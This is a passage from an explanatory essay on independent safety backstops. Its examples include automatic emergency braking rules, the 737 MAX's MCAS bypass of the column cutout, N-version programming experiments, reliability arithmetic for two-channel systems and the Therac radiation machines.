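Either design could adequately replace factory AEB, and perhaps improve on it, since lidar and a wider set of sensors should detect a stopped car at night more reliably than Ford's camera and radar did. But the protection depends on whether the two layers share sensors, computers or power. Neither company appears to have published how often its second layer intervenes, or how it performs in tests with the main system deliberately blinded, so outsiders largely have to trust that the second layer is independent.

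In June 2026 the US Department of Transportation proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal in cars with higher levels of automation, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. In a car without a pedal, a passenger who sees a danger before the automation does has no direct way to brake, so if one automated layer fails to brake, another has to.

### The US standard for emergency braking

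Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which NHTSA issued in May 2024, will require automatic emergency braking (AEB) on new cars and light trucks weighing up to 10,000 pounds. A car must avoid hitting a moving or stopped vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph. Between 62 and about 90 mph, the AEB only has to activate, and the standard does not specify how much it must slow the car. The car must also avoid hitting pedestrians at speeds up to about 45 mph, and the pedestrian requirements cover both daylight and darkness.

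Both BlueCruise crashes happened at speeds in the upper range, where the standard is loosest. To illustrate how the standard might help there, the NTSB calculated that a car traveling at 62 mph must start braking at least 146 feet from a stopped vehicle to avoid hitting it. A car traveling at 74 mph that braked equally hard from the same distance would hit the vehicle at about 39 mph. That braking would cut the risk of a serious or fatal injury from roughly 76 percent to less than 1 percent. But a system that braked much later would also meet the standard, so the board called the benefit at these speeds speculative.

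Carmakers have opposed the standard since it was published. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, recount that the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, their main US trade group, and several manufacturers asked NHTSA to reconsider it in June 2024. The agency granted little of what they asked for. The resulting amendments clarified the warning signals, corrected an error in one pedestrian test and removed some superfluous wording (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The alliance's president called the decision "disastrous" and predicted that the rule would frustrate drivers and raise prices without doing much for safety. The group sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule.

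On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving large carmakers' deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031 and giving small manufacturers until September 2032. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* attributes the delay to technology that "has not progressed as much as expected." In preliminary tests, 2025 model-year cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency is also asking for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA finalizes the change.

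Safety groups object to the delay. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which found it confounding because the same department is speeding up approval of driverless cars that rely on automatic braking. NHTSA's technical reason is credible, given what happened in San Antonio and Philadelphia, but it does not apply to the whole standard. The rule also bars deactivation of AEB except in very limited law enforcement circumstances, according to SEMA News, published by the trade association for aftermarket car parts. Removing an off switch does not require better sensors, so NHTSA could keep the original date for that part.

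The standard specifies how well a car must brake, but does not require the braking to come from sensors or a computer separate from those that drive the car. A company could presumably comply by making its driving software brake well enough and removing the older system beneath it. The NTSB found no comprehensive federal guidelines for partial automation such as BlueCruise. It asked the Department of Transportation to write some that include the simultaneous use of AEB, speed assistance and driver monitoring.

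### Who may disable it

A separate US law, 49 U.S.C. 30122, forbids manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses from knowingly disabling equipment that a carmaker installed to meet a federal safety standard. The law does not cover automatic emergency braking, which is standard on almost all new light vehicles, because carmakers have so far installed it voluntarily.

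Once a car must meet FMVSS 127, a repair shop that disabled its AEB to fit an add-on controller would be breaking the law. SEMA News reports that NHTSA expects repair businesses, and companies that alter new cars before their first sale, to avoid making a vehicle noncompliant. The prohibition does not cover owners working on their own cars, so an owner who turned on an experimental openpilot setting would not violate it, even in a car built after the deadline. A company that buys cars and converts them into driverless taxis is harder to classify, because it may count as a manufacturer or alterer depending on what it does to the cars and when.

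### The United Nations regulations

Europe, Japan and many other countries apply vehicle regulations written under a United Nations agreement that the United States has not joined. Regulation 152 covers AEB in passenger cars and vans, and the European Union has required AEB on all new cars since July 2024. The regulation lets carmakers fit an off switch if using it takes at least two deliberate actions and AEB comes back on whenever the driver restarts the car. A driver can therefore still turn AEB off for a whole trip. Ford's 2022 design similarly restored AEB at the next start.

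Regulation 157 applies to automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on a motorway and the driver may stop watching the road. The system must recognize an imminent collision and perform an emergency maneuver, braking hard if necessary. This requirement rules out restraints like Uber's action suppression, but because it applies to the controller itself, it does not provide a backup for obstacles that the controller fails to detect.

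Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver assistance that steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision, including BlueCruise. While such a system is active, it must not deactivate or suppress an emergency system, such as AEB, that is switched on. A carmaker seeking approval under this regulation therefore can't resolve a conflict over the brakes by having the assistance shut off AEB, and must work out how the two systems share control of the brakes before it sells the car.

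## Which safeguard did the 737 MAX's MCAS bypass?

MCAS, a flight-control function that Boeing added to the 737 MAX, bypassed the aft column cutout. The cutout, which earlier 737s also had, stops automatic nose-down trim when a pilot pulls back on the control column. Boeing suspended the cutout while MCAS was active because it had designed MCAS to push the nose down while the pilot was pulling back. In October 2018 and March 2019, MCAS responded to false sensor readings on two flights that crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing's fix kept the bypass but limited MCAS.

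### Stabilizer, elevator and trim

The tail of a 737 carries a small wing, the horizontal stabilizer, with hinged panels called elevators along its rear edge. The pilot moves the elevators with the control column, pulling to raise the nose and pushing to lower it. Holding the column in one position for long is tiring, so pilots trim the airplane, which means tilting the whole stabilizer until the airplane holds its attitude without force on the column. Pilots tilt it with an electric motor, which they run with thumb switches on the control wheel. The autopilot and other automatic functions can run the motor too. If the motor is off, a pilot can still tilt the stabilizer by hand with a wheel on the center console.

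The Indonesian transport safety committee's final report on the first crash, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (KNKT, 2019), gives the stabilizer's range as about 17 degrees. A cockpit indicator shows its position in units of one degree, and lower numbers mean more nose-down trim. The stabilizer is much larger than the elevators, so if it is tilted far enough nose-down, pulling the column all the way back will not raise the nose.

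### The column cutout

The column cutout protects against a runaway, in which the stabilizer keeps moving without a proper command. According to KNKT, every 737 model has switches that interrupt any trim command that opposes the pilot's elevator input. On the MAX and its predecessor, the 737 NG, each control column has a switching module that cuts the signal to the trim motor once the column moves away from neutral. Pulling back blocks nose-down trim, and pushing forward blocks nose-up trim.

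This was a good backstop because it did not depend on the flight computer being right or on the pilot working out what had failed. Pilots pull back anyway when the nose drops. Satcom Guru's *flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019), an aviation blog post, traces Boeing's confidence in such protection back to the 707. For about 60 years, the company had assumed that a runaway would normally stop while the elevators still had plenty of authority, and experience had supported that assumption.

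### Why Boeing bypassed it

The MAX has larger engines than the NG, mounted higher and farther forward. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's summary of its review of the airplane (FAA, 2020), these engines make the control column feel lighter than regulations allow near a stall and in hard maneuvers. Boeing chose to correct this with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which works only with the autopilot off and the flaps up. When the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, passes a threshold, MCAS tilts the stabilizer nose-down and the pilot has to pull harder.

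A pilot in a tight turn or close to a stall is already pulling back on the control column, so the aft cutout switch would have blocked MCAS every time it was needed. The two systems therefore conflicted, as Uber's and Volvo's radars did, and Boeing gave MCAS priority. It modified the switching module on the first officer's side so that the aft switch has no effect while MCAS is active. The flight control computer sends an MCAS Engage signal that, in the FAA's words, allows its trim commands "to bypass the aft column cutout switch". The same signal makes the trim motor run at the faster rate that automatic trim otherwise uses only with the flaps down.

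The forward switch still worked. After a high angle of attack, MCAS moves the stabilizer back nose-up, and a pilot can pause that movement by pushing the column forward. The aft switch worked again as soon as MCAS stopped, so anyone who checked it while MCAS was inactive would have found nothing wrong.

One computer, using one reading of the angle of attack, both commanded nose-down trim and disabled the switch that would have stopped it. If the reading was false, the same error that made this safeguard necessary also disabled it.

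### How far the stabilizer could move

Boeing relied on the pilots to stop a false activation. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) explains the reasoning. It is the report of the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities that examined the airplane's certification at the FAA's request. FAA guidance for test pilots often allows one second to recognize a malfunction and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move it a little over 1 degree in those four seconds, and Boeing expected a pilot to handle that easily.

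A separate certification test examined how the airplane flew when it was out of trim. It used 0.6 units of mistrim, which is what the pilots' thumb switches produce in three seconds at their flaps-up rate of 0.2 degrees per second. Three seconds at the MCAS rate would have produced 0.8 units. MCAS could move the stabilizer much farther than either amount if nobody stopped it.

| Case | Rate (degrees per second) | Time (seconds) | Stabilizer movement (degrees) |
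|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-trim certification test | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| False MCAS activation, with the assumed pilot response | 0.27 | 4 | 1.1 |
| One full MCAS activation at low speed | 0.27 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Two full activations, barely corrected | 0.27 | 18.5, plus the pause between them | 5.0 |

The last row was possible because of how MCAS reset. Whenever a pilot used the thumb switches and let go, MCAS waited five seconds and started again if the sensor still showed a high angle of attack. Each new command moved the stabilizer from its current position, and MCAS had no limit on the total movement. If an airplane were trimmed at 5 units, for example, two full activations separated only by a brief tap of the switch would bring the stabilizer to its nose-down stop in under half a minute.

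Boeing had considered repeated activations and concluded that they were no worse than a single activation, because it assumed the crew would fully restore the trim each time. The pilot's switch moves the trim at 0.2 degrees per second, so a pilot has to hold it for about 12 seconds to undo what MCAS does in nine seconds.

Satcom Guru argues that bypassing the aft cutout undermined the 0.6-unit figure. This seems right, although the figure came from a fixed three-second rule, not a calculation about the cutout. Three seconds is a believable limit on a runaway if the pilot's first pull ends it, but much less so if the pilot has to notice that the trim is moving, decide that it shouldn't be, and reach for a different control.

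JATR could find no studies supporting the FAA's assumed pilot response times. The three-second allowance goes back at least to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. In FAA studies, general aviation pilots sometimes took many seconds, and in some cases minutes, to recognize and respond to a malfunction. A NASA study of working airline pilots also found response times much longer than the guidance allows, even for events the pilots expected.

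### The Lion Air and Ethiopian flights

The first 737 MAX to crash had nearly crashed the night before. On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air crew flew it from Denpasar to Jakarta with a faulty sensor on the left side. At liftoff, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, came on and stayed on. The captain gave control to the first officer, then compared the instruments and found the first officer's display reliable. The airplane failed three times to climb as it should, and an off-duty pilot in the observer's seat warned that it was diving. The first officer said the control column was "too heavy to hold back".

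The first officer was pulling against nose-down trim, and on an earlier 737 that pull should have stopped the trim. The captain ended the runaway with two cutout switches on the center console that disconnect the trim motor. When the captain later switched the motor back on, the nose dropped again, so the captain switched the motor off for the rest of the flight. The crew flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand.

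The captain's written report listed disagreements between the airspeed and altitude displays and a warning light about the control feel system. It left out the stick shaker, the runaway and the use of the cutout switches. Someone had returned those switches to their normal position after landing. The next morning the same airplane took off as Lion Air Flight 610 and crashed into the Java Sea minutes later, killing all 189 people on board. Its flight recorder shows stabilizer movements that the FAA and Boeing judged consistent with repeated MCAS activations.

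The FAA concluded from the earlier flight that an average crew with no prior warning could handle the failure using existing procedures, and it ordered airlines to give pilots a revised runaway checklist. That one success was weak evidence, since the next crew to face the same failure did not recover. The Denpasar crew also had a third pilot watching, and its captain handed over control before checking the instruments, which KNKT takes as a possible sign that the captain knew about the airplane's earlier instrument faults and newly replaced sensor.

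Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, shortly after leaving Addis Ababa with 157 people on board. According to the Aviation Safety Network, the second MCAS activation ran for seven seconds before the captain interrupted it with the thumb switches. The captain then held nose-up trim for nine seconds, which canceled that activation but left the airplane out of trim. Pilot trim moves the stabilizer more slowly than MCAS, so the captain needed nine seconds to undo seven seconds of MCAS movement, a little under 2 degrees.

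When MCAS commanded nose-down trim a third time, the stabilizer did not move, which suggests that the crew had used the console switches to cut power to the trim motor. The aircraft was still badly out of trim, and the captain repeatedly asked the first officer to help pull. Near the end of the flight the stabilizer moved nose-down again, so the motor must have had power again.

### The console switches

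The console switches were the remaining way to stop MCAS completely, and they also worked differently on the MAX. KNKT reports that moving either switch to cutout removes power from the motor, so neither automatic trim nor the pilots' thumb switches can move the stabilizer. On earlier 737s, according to Satcom Guru's *connecting dots from command to action* (2019), one switch cut off the pilots' electric trim and the other cut off the autopilot's. With that arrangement, a crew could have disconnected the automatic trim and kept the thumb switches. KNKT's report confirms only how the MAX's switches work, so the account of the older arrangement rests on the blog. Satcom Guru links the redesign partly to MCAS and admits not knowing the other reasons.

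The change mattered most to a crew that used the cutout switches late. With the motor off, pilots can move the stabilizer only with the hand wheel, which JATR notes becomes harder to turn as speed rises and the airplane gets further out of trim. JATR also found that pilots' training did not specifically cover this. A crew had to restore the trim with the thumb switches before cutting the power, in an emergency they were supposed to resolve in four seconds.

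### How much the bypass mattered

Nurcahyo Utomo, an Indonesian investigator, declined to name a dominant cause of the Lion Air crash. According to Malaysiakini, he told reporters that nine factors had contributed and that the accident might not have happened if any one of them had been absent. The bypass has to be weighed against several of these factors.

The most obvious safeguard MCAS bypassed was the second angle-of-attack sensor, because it used the sensor on one side of the airplane and ignored the one on the other. On the Lion Air airplane, a repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor. An alert that the two sensors disagreed should have been standard on every MAX, but because of a software error it worked only for the airlines that had bought an optional display. About a fifth of airlines had bought it, and Lion Air was not among them. Maintenance had little chance of catching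 the fault after the Denpasar flight, because the captain's report was incomplete and the troubleshooting steps for the reported symptoms did not include a test of the sensor's values.

A bad sensor was not usually fatal on a 737. Boeing records cited by KNKT list 27 reports of 737 stick shakers going off during or shortly after takeoff between 2001 and 2018. In 26 of them the crew returned, diverted or continued to their destination, and the outcome of the other is unknown. The reports may not all involve the same fault, but they suggest that pilots can generally cope with a false stall warning if the stabilizer stays where they put it.

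Around early 2016, Boeing had also removed a description of MCAS from the draft pilots' operating manual. Pilots who knew that pulling back stops the trim therefore had no way to learn about the exception. JATR adds that the omission left the FAA board responsible for pilot training unable to judge what training the MAX required.

The crews' performance is the most disputed cause. The Indonesian report found deficiencies in the Lion Air crew's communication and manual flying. In comments on Ethiopia's final report, published in 2022, the NTSB agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause but said the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. The NTSB also thought a bird had probably struck the sensor, while the Ethiopian investigators attributed its failure to an electrical fault.

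The American objection is only partly fair. The Denpasar crew did recover, but the crew was not a very independent safeguard on these flights. The false reading that set off MCAS also set off the stick shaker and the airspeed and altitude warnings, so the pilots had to diagnose a trim problem amid several other alarms with the same source. JATR found that Boeing's analysis had not adequately considered this common-cause failure of the controller and the people backing it up. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), the Indonesian investigators also found that Boeing had never tried the Lion Air scenario in its simulator.

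If the aft cutout had stayed in force, the pilots' pulling would probably have stopped each false activation early, whether or not they understood what was happening. It would also have stopped the genuine activations, so Boeing could have kept the cutout only by finding another way to correct the column feel. Boeing's mistake was to replace a safeguard that pilots triggered by instinct with one that depended on a quick and correct diagnosis.

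### A review of one change at a time

The MAX was an amended version of an existing design, and under the FAA's rules for such airplanes, reviewers focus on each change and the areas it affects. JATR found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process, and that it worked well enough for separate changes but not for their combined effect. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the NG, and MCAS did not alter them, so they fell outside the review of the change. But the sensors could affect MCAS, and they did in both accidents. The panel recommended that reviewers also consider "areas affecting a change".

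Boeing first intended MCAS for high-speed turns. After flight tests showed unacceptable behavior near a stall, the company extended it to low speeds, where the stabilizer has less effect and has to move further. Boeing still regarded high speed as the critical case, so it did not update the safety assessment. JATR found no documented safety analysis for versions of the MCAS software after Revision C, but the FAA certified the airplane with Revision E.

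Boeing had analyzed only the combination of sensor faults it considered worst, with one sensor lost and the other giving false readings. It had already rated that case catastrophic, so it did not repeat the analysis when it added MCAS. Boeing did not examine the simpler fault of one bad sensor and one good one.

Some FAA staff knew about MCAS, but separate groups each had only part of the information, and the agency delegated the review of important safety documents to Boeing employees authorized to act on its behalf. Boeing's engineers did not consider the function novel, partly because a military tanker based on the 767 already had a version of it. JATR disagreed because MCAS used the stabilizer to change how the control column felt, while earlier 737s had used it to trim the airplane. The panel believed that FAA specialists who knew the details would probably have demanded a separate analysis,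 which would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevators. That judgment benefits from hindsight, but simple arithmetic would have been enough to raise the question.

### What Boeing repaired

The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020. It kept MCAS because the airplane would not meet handling rules without it or something comparable. The bypass also stayed, since MCAS still has to work while the pilot is pulling back on the control column.

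Boeing changed what MCAS can do once it has bypassed the switch. The software now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. Losing MCAS does little harm, since in a limited simulator session JATR saw nothing unsafe in high-speed turns without it. MCAS also now acts only once each time the angle of attack rises, and using the thumb switches no longer resets it.

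The most important change for the lost safeguard is a limit on how far MCAS can move the stabilizer in total. The software records the stabilizer's position when MCAS first acts. If MCAS moves it too far from there, MCAS shuts down for the rest of the flight, while the elevators still have enough authority for the pilots to hold the airplane level without the thumb or console switches. Boeing's *737 max software updates* promises that MCAS can never command more than the crew can counteract by pulling back on the column. On earlier 737s, pulling back also stopped the stabilizer motor. It no longer does, but it is again enough to keep control of the airplane.

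The FAA also required protection against faults in the flight control computers. Each of the two computers now checks the other's trim commands against its own calculation. If they disagree for a total of one second, the checking computer takes over and blocks the other's commands. Boeing also added a software copy of the column cutout in case the mechanical switch fails. Like the original, the copy lets nose-down commands through while MCAS is engaged.

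The new limit is less independent than the old switch because it is software in the same computers that run MCAS, though the check by the second computer partly makes up for this. The repair is still a clear improvement on the original MAX, because the FAA required that safe flight after a stabilizer failure no longer depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure.

### A comparison with Asiana 214

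To support its criticism of the four-second assumption, JATR quotes an NTSB report warning that surprised crews tend to respond late or wrongly. The report concerns Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777 that struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco in July 2013, killing three passengers. The 777's autothrottle, which adjusts engine thrust to hold a chosen speed, can normally engage by itself if the airplane gets too slow. During the approach, the pilot flying unintentionally put it into a mode called HOLD, in which it neither moves the thrust levers nor engages at low speed. The pilot believed it was still maintaining airspeed.

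In one mode, the 777, like the MAX, lacked a protection that pilots were used to, and the NTSB criticized Boeing's documentation for describing the system inadequately. But no controller on the 777 was counteracting the crew's inputs. The thrust levers still worked as usual, and pushing them forward a few seconds earlier might have prevented the crash.

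## How much protection does an independent layer add?

A backstop that fails one time in ten when needed cuts harm tenfold if its failures are independent of the controller's. Often they aren't, because a scene that causes one system to fail tends to cause the other to fail too, so the same backstop may only halve the harm. Very simple backstops, such as the hardware interlocks on the Therac-20 radiation machine, largely avoid this problem, but automatic emergency braking (AEB) does not. US crash data suggest that AEB halves rear-end crashes when people are driving, but that figure can't be assumed to hold when software is driving.

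### The basic arithmetic

Suppose a controller fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and its backstop misses one in ten of those failures. Harm then occurs once in 100,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 machines, each running 1,000 hours a year, would have 100 dangerous controller failures a year, and 10 of them would do harm. If engineers removed the backstop, all 100 would do harm, and the controller would have to fail a tenth as often to bring the number back to 10. If the backstop had missed only one failure in 100, the controller would have to fail a hundredth as often to make up for its removal.

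With the backstop still in place, a controller that is ten times better would do harm only once in a million hours. The improvement would make up for the protection lost by removing the backstop, but removal is justified only if the backstop itself has drawbacks.

The improvement also takes a long time to prove. A controller has to run for about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure before engineers can conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that it fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours. They can measure a backstop's miss rate much faster, because they can deliberately create the conditions it is meant to respond to.

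### When hard scenes defeat both systems

The tenfold figure assumes that the backstop is equally likely to miss any of the controller's failures. Suppose instead that it misses 5 percent of demands in easy scenes and 60 percent in hard ones, such as a dark road in heavy rain. If one demand in ten comes in a hard scene, the backstop misses 10.5 percent of all demands (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 60). An engineer who tested it on a representative sample of scenes would conclude that it misses about one demand in ten.

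But the controller fails more often in hard scenes. If 80 percent of its failures happen there, the backstop misses 49 percent of all failures (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 60) and only about halves the harm. If one scene in ten is hard, an 80 percent share means the controller is 36 times as likely to fail in a hard scene as in an easy one, which is plausible for software that drives well in daylight.

In general, the probability that two systems both fail is the product of their separate failure probabilities plus a covariance, which measures how far the same demands are difficult for both (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012, *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*). In the example, the product accounts for 10.5 of the 49 percentage points and the covariance for the other 38.5.

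| Arrangement | Controller failures missed | Harm once in |
|---|---|---|
| No backstop | 100% | 10,000 hours |
| Backstop, failures spread evenly over scenes | 10.5% | about 95,000 hours |
| Same backstop, 80% of failures in hard scenes | 49% | about 20,000 hours |
| Backstop that misses 25% in every kind of scene | 25% | 40,000 hours |

The backstop in the last row would do much worse in a general test, but it protects twice as well beneath this controller. It might use a cruder sensor that is unaffected by darkness. An engineer choosing a backstop should therefore test it on cases where the controller fails.

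Correlation also affects how much harm a better controller prevents. Of the controller's 100 failures in a million hours, 80 occur in hard scenes and 20 in easy ones. The backstop lets through 48 of the failures in hard scenes and one of those in easy scenes. If the developers fix every failure in easy scenes, the controller fails 20 percent less often, but the number of harmful events falls only from 49 to 48.

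### The cost of false activations

A backstop's false activations also cost something. Let λ be the number of controller failures per hour, m the share that the backstop misses, and H the cost of the harm when nothing stops a failure. Let f be the number of false activations per hour and c the cost of each. Without the backstop, the expected cost per hour is λH. With it, the cost is λmH + fc. Keeping the backstop pays if

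λ(1 − m)H > fc

or, in words, if the harm it prevents costs more than its false activations. Littlewood and Rushby derive a longer version that counts unnecessary actions by both systems.

Suppose the backstop activates falsely once in 1,000 hours, which is ten times for every controller failure. If it misses 10 percent of those failures, it is worth keeping as long as an accident does more than 11 times as much harm as a false activation. If it misses 49 percent, an accident must do about 20 times as much harm. A pedestrian's death is easily worse than 20 needless stops on a quiet street. On a fast road, though, a needless stop can itself cause a crash. If one false activation in ten did as much harm as the accidents the backstop is meant to prevent, switching it off would be the right decision.

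A backstop becomes less useful as the controller improves, because controller failures become rarer but false activations don't necessarily. Suppose an accident does 1,000 times as much harm as a false activation and the backstop misses 10 percent of demands. Removing the backstop then reduces total harm only if the controller fails less than once in 900,000 hours. That is 90 times better than the controller in the example, whereas a tenfold improvement is enough to restore the old level of safety. By this arithmetic, a backstop is most useful beneath an immature controller, such as the one Uber was testing when it switched off Volvo's backstop.

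### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Some engineers hoped to get independence through N-version programming, in which different people separately write versions of the same program, the versions run side by side, and the majority decides the output. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently.

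Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from a single specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another and answered their questions by email to avoid giving accidental hints. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass 200 random tests. These tests were different for each program so that they would not filter out the same faults from all of them. All 27 programs then ran the same million tests, and any difference from the output of a heavily tested reference program counted as a failure.

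Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23, including those six, were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, at least two would have failed together on only about 126 tests, a figure calculated from the statistic that Knight and Leveson report.

The results for particular pairs matter more to someone choosing a backstop. Version 20, from Irvine, failed on 936 of the million tests. If its failures had been independent, it would have failed on about one in 1,000 of the tests that any other program got wrong. It came close to that with Virginia's version 6, failing on 3 of the 1,149 tests that version 6 got wrong. But it failed on all 323 tests that Virginia's version 8 got wrong. Testing version 20 alone could not have shown that it would be an excellent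 backstop for version 6 and a useless one for version 8.

The students had made similar mistakes without copying. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as zero. About half of the 45 faults appeared in two or more programs. Even the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. The researchers asked which parts of the problem were hardest and got similar answers.

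Knight and Leveson caution that they studied one problem and short programs, and that N-version programming may still be useful. When some supporters of the technique attacked the experiment, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Littlewood and Rushby think the pessimism that followed the experiment went too far. They point to evidence, some of it from Knight and Leveson, that using different versions can improve reliability considerably on average. But an average is little help to an engineer with one particular pair of systems, as version 20 illustrates.

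Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the very high reliability the most critical systems need, no experiment can justify the assumption that versions fail independently. The question has become current again because language models have made extra versions easy to produce. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people have started to experiment with many programs written to one specification. Programs from a single model may well share more misunderstandings than the programs written by 27 students did.

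### A backstop simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoid much of this difficulty by pairing a complex system with a very simple one. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults, so it was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less.

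A system as simple as the secondary one might have no design faults at all. Littlewood and Rushby call it "possibly perfect", where perfect means that it would never fail in a critical way however long it ran. Let pA be the probability that the complex system fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that the simple system is not perfect. Then

probability that both fail on a demand ≤ pA × pB

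Both systems can fail together only if the complex one fails and the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which an imperfect simple system fails whenever the complex one does. The complex system may fail on some demands and not others, but the simple system's design is either perfect or imperfect before any demand arrives. Once the probabilities of failure and imperfection are known, the two events are therefore independent, and multiplying their probabilities gives the probability that both systems fail. The covariance disappears because no demand, however hard, can make a perfect system fail.

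This result depends on several assumptions. Each system must be able to make the plant safe by itself, and the two must share almost nothing. The engineers must also have identified the critical failures correctly, since a system that perfectly meets the wrong requirement may give no protection. The formula covers design faults but not worn or broken parts, which Littlewood and Rushby consider easy to add.

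Nobody knows pA or pB exactly, and an assessor's doubts about them may be linked. If the complex system fails a test, the assessor may wonder whether the engineers misunderstood the requirements for both systems. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term, C, for causes common to both. The bound becomes roughly C + pA × pB, where pA and pB are now the assessor's estimates. In their example, C is one in 100,000, pA is one in 1,000 and pB is one in 100, so the total is two in 100,000, half of it from C. Improving both pA and pB to one in 10,000 would cut the product a thousandfold but only about halve the total, because C would stay the same.

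A pB of one in 100 means that the assessor is 99 percent confident that the backstop will never miss a demand because of a design fault, not that it misses one demand in 100. If the assessor is wrong, every copy of the backstop has the same fault. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax the requirement from perfect to "quasi-perfect", meaning that failures are too rare to matter in practice.

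A thermal cut-out or a mechanical interlock could plausibly meet such a standard, but AEB could not. It has to recognize cars and pedestrians from imperfect sensor data and is certain to miss some, so the covariance remains for AEB.

Littlewood and Rushby also describe an incident in which another computer ignored a good backstop. On February 8, 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge of moving the fuel gave the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel and could warn of a low level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that device unless it counted both fuel-control computers as failed, which it did not. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false warnings.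 The crew landed safely in Amsterdam, and the investigators recommended that the separate device always be able to raise the alarm.

### One software fault in two radiation machines

The Therac-20 and the Therac-25 allow a real-world comparison because they shared a software fault, which Leveson and Turner describe. Both machines could treat patients with electrons or X-rays, and making X-rays takes a much stronger electron beam. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, a Therac-25 operator entered X-ray mode by mistake, then moved the cursor back up and changed the entry to electrons. The software took about eight seconds to set the magnets that steer the beam, and for most of that time it did not register changes. If the operator finished editing within those eight seconds, the screen showed electrons and the turntable moved to its electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray settings. The software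 did not check for this mismatch.

The Therac-25's beam burned the patient even though the machine had an automatic shutoff. The shutoff waited for three high readings in a row, which took about 0.3 seconds. When engineers at the manufacturer, AECL, reproduced the fault, they measured a dose of 25,000 rads, compared with around 200 in a typical treatment. The fault appeared only when someone typed quickly, so practiced operators were more likely to trigger it. The AECL engineer who first tried to reproduce the fault couldn't until the clinic's physicist explained how fast to type.

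The same fault blew fuses on the Therac-20. The University of Chicago used one to teach students, and its physicist, Frank Borger, had noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class began. This could happen three times a week and then stop for months. After hearing about Tyler, Borger experimented and found that certain ways of editing the treatment settings triggered the fault. New students triggered it because they made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Each time, separate circuits that monitored the beam kept it from turning on.

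The blown fuses were therefore real demands, but to the people in Chicago they must have looked like false activations. Removing the circuits to stop the nuisance would have exposed patients to the fault. An engineer who counts real demands as false activations when applying the break-even condition overstates f and understates λ, and both errors make removal look more justified than it is.

The comparison doesn't show exactly how much the interlocks reduced risk, because nobody counted how often the fault occurred on either machine. The fault also explains only the Tyler accidents, two of the six known overdoses. But the interlocks checked the machine's physical state, so there was no reason to expect a mistake about keystroke timing to affect them. It therefore makes sense here to multiply the software's probability of failure by the interlocks'.

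AECL eventually reached a similar conclusion. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a note that accompanies Leveson and Turner's investigation, describes the company's analysis after the accidents. AECL assumed, based on the machine's past performance, that each kind of software failure would occur once in 10,000 hours. The note criticizes this assumption, comparing it to giving every part of a car the same failure rate. AECL also hired a consultant to inspect the most dangerous parts of the code. The consultant found no way for beam scanning or energy selection to produce a wrong result, but the code was too complex to inspire much confidence. AECL therefore added interlocks that did not depend on the computer, which was sensible because independent protection is most valuable when the controller's failure rate is unknown.

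### What AEB does for human drivers

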